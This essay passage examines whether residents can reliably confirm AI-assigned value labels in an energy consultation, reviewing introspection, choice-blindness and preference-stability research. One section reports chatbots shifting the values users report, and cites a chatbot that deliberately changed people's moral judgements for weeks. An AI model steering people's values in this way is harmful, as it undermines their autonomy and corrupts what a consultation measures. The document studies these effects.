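In one experiment that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, Valins and Ray (1967) showed slides to people who were afraid of snakes and played them sounds they believed were their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up at slides that announced an electric shock but never at pictures of snakes, which implied that snakes didn't frighten them much. These participants then went closer to a live boa constrictor than participants who thought the sounds were just noise. But when asked directly how frightened of snakes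 they were, their answers showed no such change. In most of the similar studies they reviewed, Nisbett and Wilson also found that people's behaviour changed but their descriptions of their feelings didn't.

In another of their studies, summarised in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, passers-by judged the quality of clothes laid out in a row and strongly favoured whatever was on the right. They gave other reasons for their choices; nobody mentioned the position, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered. In the best-known version, the items were identical pairs of stockings, so differences in quality cannot have explained the preference.

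If residents explain their choices in this way, asking them to check their value labels achieves little. An annotator who reads that a resident wants the municipality to take charge will choose "leadership" because it is the obvious value, and a resident who guesses the same way will confirm it. Their agreement would add no evidence, because both got the label from the same common assumption.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking study because they are wrong about what introspection is supposed to detect. This seems partly right. A value label isn't meant to name every influence on a choice. If a resident gave an option more points because it came first on the screen, none of the listed values would describe that influence, so failing to report it wouldn't be a mistake about values. But the shoppers also named qualities that can't have made the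 difference. A resident who also names such a quality will confirm a value that played no part in the choice.

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues reported an effect they call *choice blindness*. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In a few rounds, they used a card trick to hand over the other face. Participants noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down. In *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006), Johansson, Hall and colleagues compared these explanations with those people gave for faces they had actually chosen, and found very few differences.

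Checking a label is more like this experiment than the stockings one, because the resident also receives a record of their own choice and has to notice if it is wrong. But people have little reason to care which of two strangers they picked a moment ago, whereas a resident can reread what they wrote and probably has firmer views on wind turbines.

### Comparing reports with a hundred choices

The evidence in favour of asking people is more recent. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

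Separately, Morris and colleagues used a computer model to find the weights that best predicted each person's 100 choices. Weights ran from 1, for an attribute that counts fully in favour of a home, to −1, for one that counts fully against it. They then correlated each person's nine reported weights with the nine fitted ones. They ran the study twice with homes and once with real films. In the film version, participants had to watch the trailer of a film they had chosen.

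Similar studies in the 1970s and 1980s assumed that everyone gives each attribute its own weight and adds them all up, but only 40% of these participants did. Others decided by a single attribute, counted all the attributes they used equally, or noted which home was better on an attribute but not by how much. The model therefore also had to identify each person's method, and participants had to say which of the three shortcuts they had used.

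| | Homes, same choices for all | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| For each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| People who described their method correctly (chance: 17%) | 35% | 36% | 47% |

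About half of the participants in the studies of homes used a single attribute, so they could score perfectly just by naming it. The second row shows that the result doesn't depend on those participants. The result also surprised specialists. When Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists, they predicted an average correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted a correlation as high as 0.80.

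A person could reach these scores without introspection, by looking back over their choices and inferring what they must have cared about. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed observers all of one participant's choices and paid them for estimating that participant's weights accurately. The observers had the same common assumptions as the participants, plus an incentive the participants lacked. The observers' average correlation was still 0.17 lower than the participants' for homes (about 0.63) and 0.25 lower for films (about 0.32).

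This is good evidence against the strongest form of Nisbett and Wilson's claim. It doesn't quite prove that people observe their own reasoning, since participants may also have remembered what they cared about the last time they moved house. But if such memories explained the result, we would expect people with more experience of renting or films to be more accurate, and they weren't. Participants knew something about their reasons that a careful reader of their choices didn't, and for a consultation it hardly matters where that knowledge came from.

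People's reports agreed well with their choices when the options varied on nine attributes over 100 choices, so the large gap between points and motivations in the Frisian energy survey is probably due more to its six options and common matrix than to any inability of residents to tell what they valued.

#### What may not carry over to an energy survey

Morris and colleagues made self-knowledge fairly easy. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't say they would have to report it. The attributes were on the screen throughout, whereas the Frisian residents saw no list of values and divided their points only once. Morris and colleagues warn that attributes may be harder to report when a choice presents them less explicitly.

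Knowing which attribute drove a choice is also different from knowing which value did. Someone may know that they chose a home for its size but be unsure whether they wanted comfort, room for guests or a way to impress colleagues. Similarly, a resident may know that they backed large-scale generation because it keeps turbines away from their village, but not whether they were concerned about the landscape, the price of their house or a fair distribution of burdens. The studies of homes and films didn't test whether people can identify the values behind the attributes they chose.

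Farber (2026) reports a much less favourable result in a thesis on food. The 471 participants made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. The rankings and choices agreed about what mattered most for only 12.9% of participants. Farber concludes that people have limited awareness of their reasons. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much weight someone gives each of nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that accurate estimates for one person require many choices. Some of Farber's participants may have ranked the attributes correctly but disagreed with a poor estimate of their weights.

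Even in the more favourable studies, people's accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Their scores on questionnaires about self-reflection and insight didn't predict who was more accurate. A municipality therefore can't identify the residents whose self-reports are most reliable by asking them how well they know themselves.

### Whether people reject a wrong label

A resident who knows the right answer may still accept a wrong label, because saying yes is quicker than choosing another value and contradicting an official screen can feel rude or risky. The tendency to say yes regardless of content is called *agreement bias*. *Social desirability* is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. At least one of the people whose reactions to inferred values were described earlier, after reading a fluent explanation, gave up an objection that looked correct.

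Agreement bias makes every label look more accurate than it is, while social desirability favours particular values. For example, a resident who is worried about the price of their house will readily confirm "nature and landscape", but might hesitate to confirm "my property". The experiments with homes and films are a weak test of this, because people have no reason to be ashamed of preferences such as wanting a large kitchen. Morris and colleagues expect more trouble with choices that affect other people, where someone may prefer to hide a motive or not to know about it.

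A consultation could measure both tendencies by borrowing from the choice-blindness experiments and showing some residents labels that researchers know are wrong. Suppose residents reject 10% of the labels a model assigned and half of the wrong labels the researchers planted. If they also reject half of the model's wrong labels and none of its correct ones, then about 20% of the model's labels are wrong, twice as many as the corrections suggest. If residents accept a planted "cooperation" more often than a planted "cost-effectiveness", the council knows that the confirmed labels overstate cooperation relative to cost-effectiveness.

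The planted labels would have to be plausible, because anybody can reject an absurd one. Telling citizens something false in an official consultation is also hard to defend, even with an explanation afterwards. It would be better to run this test with paid volunteers who read the same six options.

### Whether the same person answers the same way twice

Some corrections will occur simply because people don't always give the same answer. In the kidney study mentioned earlier, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024), people changed 10–18% of their answers when controversial pairs of patients came up again in other sessions.

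A pop-up also asked participants to confirm their choices, and they used it to go back in fewer than 2% of trials. Most of the changes between sessions therefore can't be slips that people would have noticed a second later. A confirmation screen is also a poor test of whether an answer will last, because people confirmed almost everything, including answers they would change in another session.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeated the study with many more people. The results cover 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, such as life years gained, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with their positions and the order of their features randomised so that participants wouldn't recognise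 them.

On average, participants changed their answers to these pairs 6–20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. They changed their answers more often when the features were evenly split, when they took many features into account, and, to a lesser extent, when they thought for longer. This is awkward for a consultation, because residents with several competing reasons most need to be asked about their values, and their answers are probably the least stable.

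These figures may be too low for the general public. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and fewer than a third of those completed three sessions. The ones who came back were probably more conscientious than the rest.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed. Random slips alone wouldn't produce this pattern. Some participants seemed to simplify over time and rely on fewer features. Others varied without clear direction, perhaps because of tiredness or the time of day. Keswani and colleagues think that an AI system should follow a person who has changed their mind after reflection and ignore one who is merely tired, but that choices alone don't show which has happened.

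For a consultation, this means that a rate of corrections is hard to interpret without knowing how often people contradict themselves. Suppose a resident departs from their usual answer 15% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two answers to the same question will then differ in

$$2\times 0.15\times 0.85\approx 26\%$$

of cases, even though nobody has suggested anything and the resident's values haven't changed. If residents "corrected" a quarter of their own labels from the month before, the council would have learned little about whether those labels were wrong. (The kidney studies measured choices, not stated reasons, which may be more stable or less.)

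The form of the question can also affect people's answers. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) reports that people's moral judgements can fully reverse when the task used to express them changes, and that this happened more among people who trust their intuition. Dividing points and picking a value from a list are also different tasks, so some residents may give conflicting answers even though both are sincere and neither is a mistake.

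### What a conversation does to reported values

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) tested whether talking to a language model changes the values that people report. Their 200 American participants read three real dilemmas. In one, someone is offered a better-paid job in another city, but their partner likes the city where they live now. After each dilemma, participants wrote advice to the person and then answered 19 questions from Schwartz's questionnaire about their own values.

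Only the second dilemma involved AI. Fifty participants each discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The models had instructions to act as a thinking partner, and not to argue for any value or recommend a decision. The other 50 participants, the control group, saw the same screen but couldn't reply. They read roughly 350 words in which the same three models had restated the dilemma's considerations.

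The main measure was *personal focus*, the weight people gave to values such as achievement, power and independence compared with values such as tradition, security and concern for others. Participants answered on a six-point scale. Right after the conversation, personal focus had risen more than in the control group, by 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These differences are 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations, about as large as the effects in experiments designed to change people's values. Most of the rise came from higher ratings of achievement, power and similar values, while ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

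After the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08 and no longer significant. That round took about six minutes, so the measurable effect disappeared quickly. But part of the gap closed because the control group's personal focus kept rising, by 0.11 between the second and third rounds, while the other groups' personal focus fell by 0.20 to 0.27. On average, the people who had talked to a model were still somewhat more focused on personal values than when they started.

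The conversations also took almost four minutes longer than reading the text, so the study can't show whether the model's replies caused the shift or people would have shifted anyway with the extra time to think. Participants' ratings of the model didn't indicate who had shifted.

An energy consultation that asked about labels through a chatbot would measure values when this effect is strongest. A short question on a form might have a smaller effect. The shift is an average over many questions, and Rahman and colleagues don't report how often it changed the order of a person's values, which the Delft methods estimate. Values that are nearly equal could easily switch order.

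Some influences last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people spent five minutes with a chatbot that was trying to change their moral judgements. Their judgements changed for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. Rahman and colleagues also cite a study in which people did a 30-minute exercise to convince themselves to care about others, which still had an effect after four weeks.

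### Clarification or suggestion

There is a good objection to calling these answers distorted. If people construct their value preferences while deciding, as Liscio holds, a resident may have had no settled ranking before being asked. In that case, the answer they reach by thinking about the question is the best account of their values that exists, because there was no earlier answer for the question to distort.

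As with motivations written after dividing the points, this is a reason to trust the answer as a considered view, but not as an explanation of the earlier choice. Treating it as an explanation would also cause a practical problem for active learning, because the model could learn to assign the landscape value to a text whose author hadn't yet thought of the landscape.

The reply also applies equally whether people reached a view by reflection or took it from someone else, since in both cases they report what they now think. Asking them which happened won't help much. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment by Bem and McConnell (1970) in which people wrote an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt they had done so freely moved towards the essay's position. When the experimenters asked them what they had thought a week before, they gave their new opinion. A control group remembered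 its old opinions correctly.

The researcher therefore needs to record which value people choose before asking them about a specific one, and to vary which one the question names. Suppose several hundred residents wrote motivations that could be about either landscape or cost. The software first asks them all to pick a value from the full list. Some days later, it asks a random third "Was this about the landscape?" and another third "Was this about the cost?". The last third rereads what they wrote for the same amount of time, with no suggestion. Everyone then picks a value again.

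If 70% of the first group now choose landscape but only 40% of the second do, then the answers of at least 30% of residents depend on which question they got, which means the questions are suggesting answers. If all three groups give similar answers, and these differ from what people said at the start, then the change came from thinking about it rather than from the wording.

A month later, the residents would pick a value again, without a prompt, and divide points among some new options. A comparison group, which had picked a value at the start but never had to think about it again, would do the same. If reflection clarifies values, the residents who reflected should contradict themselves less often than the comparison group, and the values they pick should better predict how they divide the new points. Lasting answers alone wouldn't show that reflection had clarified anything, since the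 effect of a suggestion can also last for weeks. If the landscape and cost groups still differ after a month, the original question is still affecting their answers, even if people now hold their views sincerely.

Some residents might accept whichever label they saw and defend it well. They may be suggestible, but they may also have cared about both values and agreed easily with either one. The Delft rankings allow ties, and a tie would record these residents' values more accurately than their confirmation of either label.
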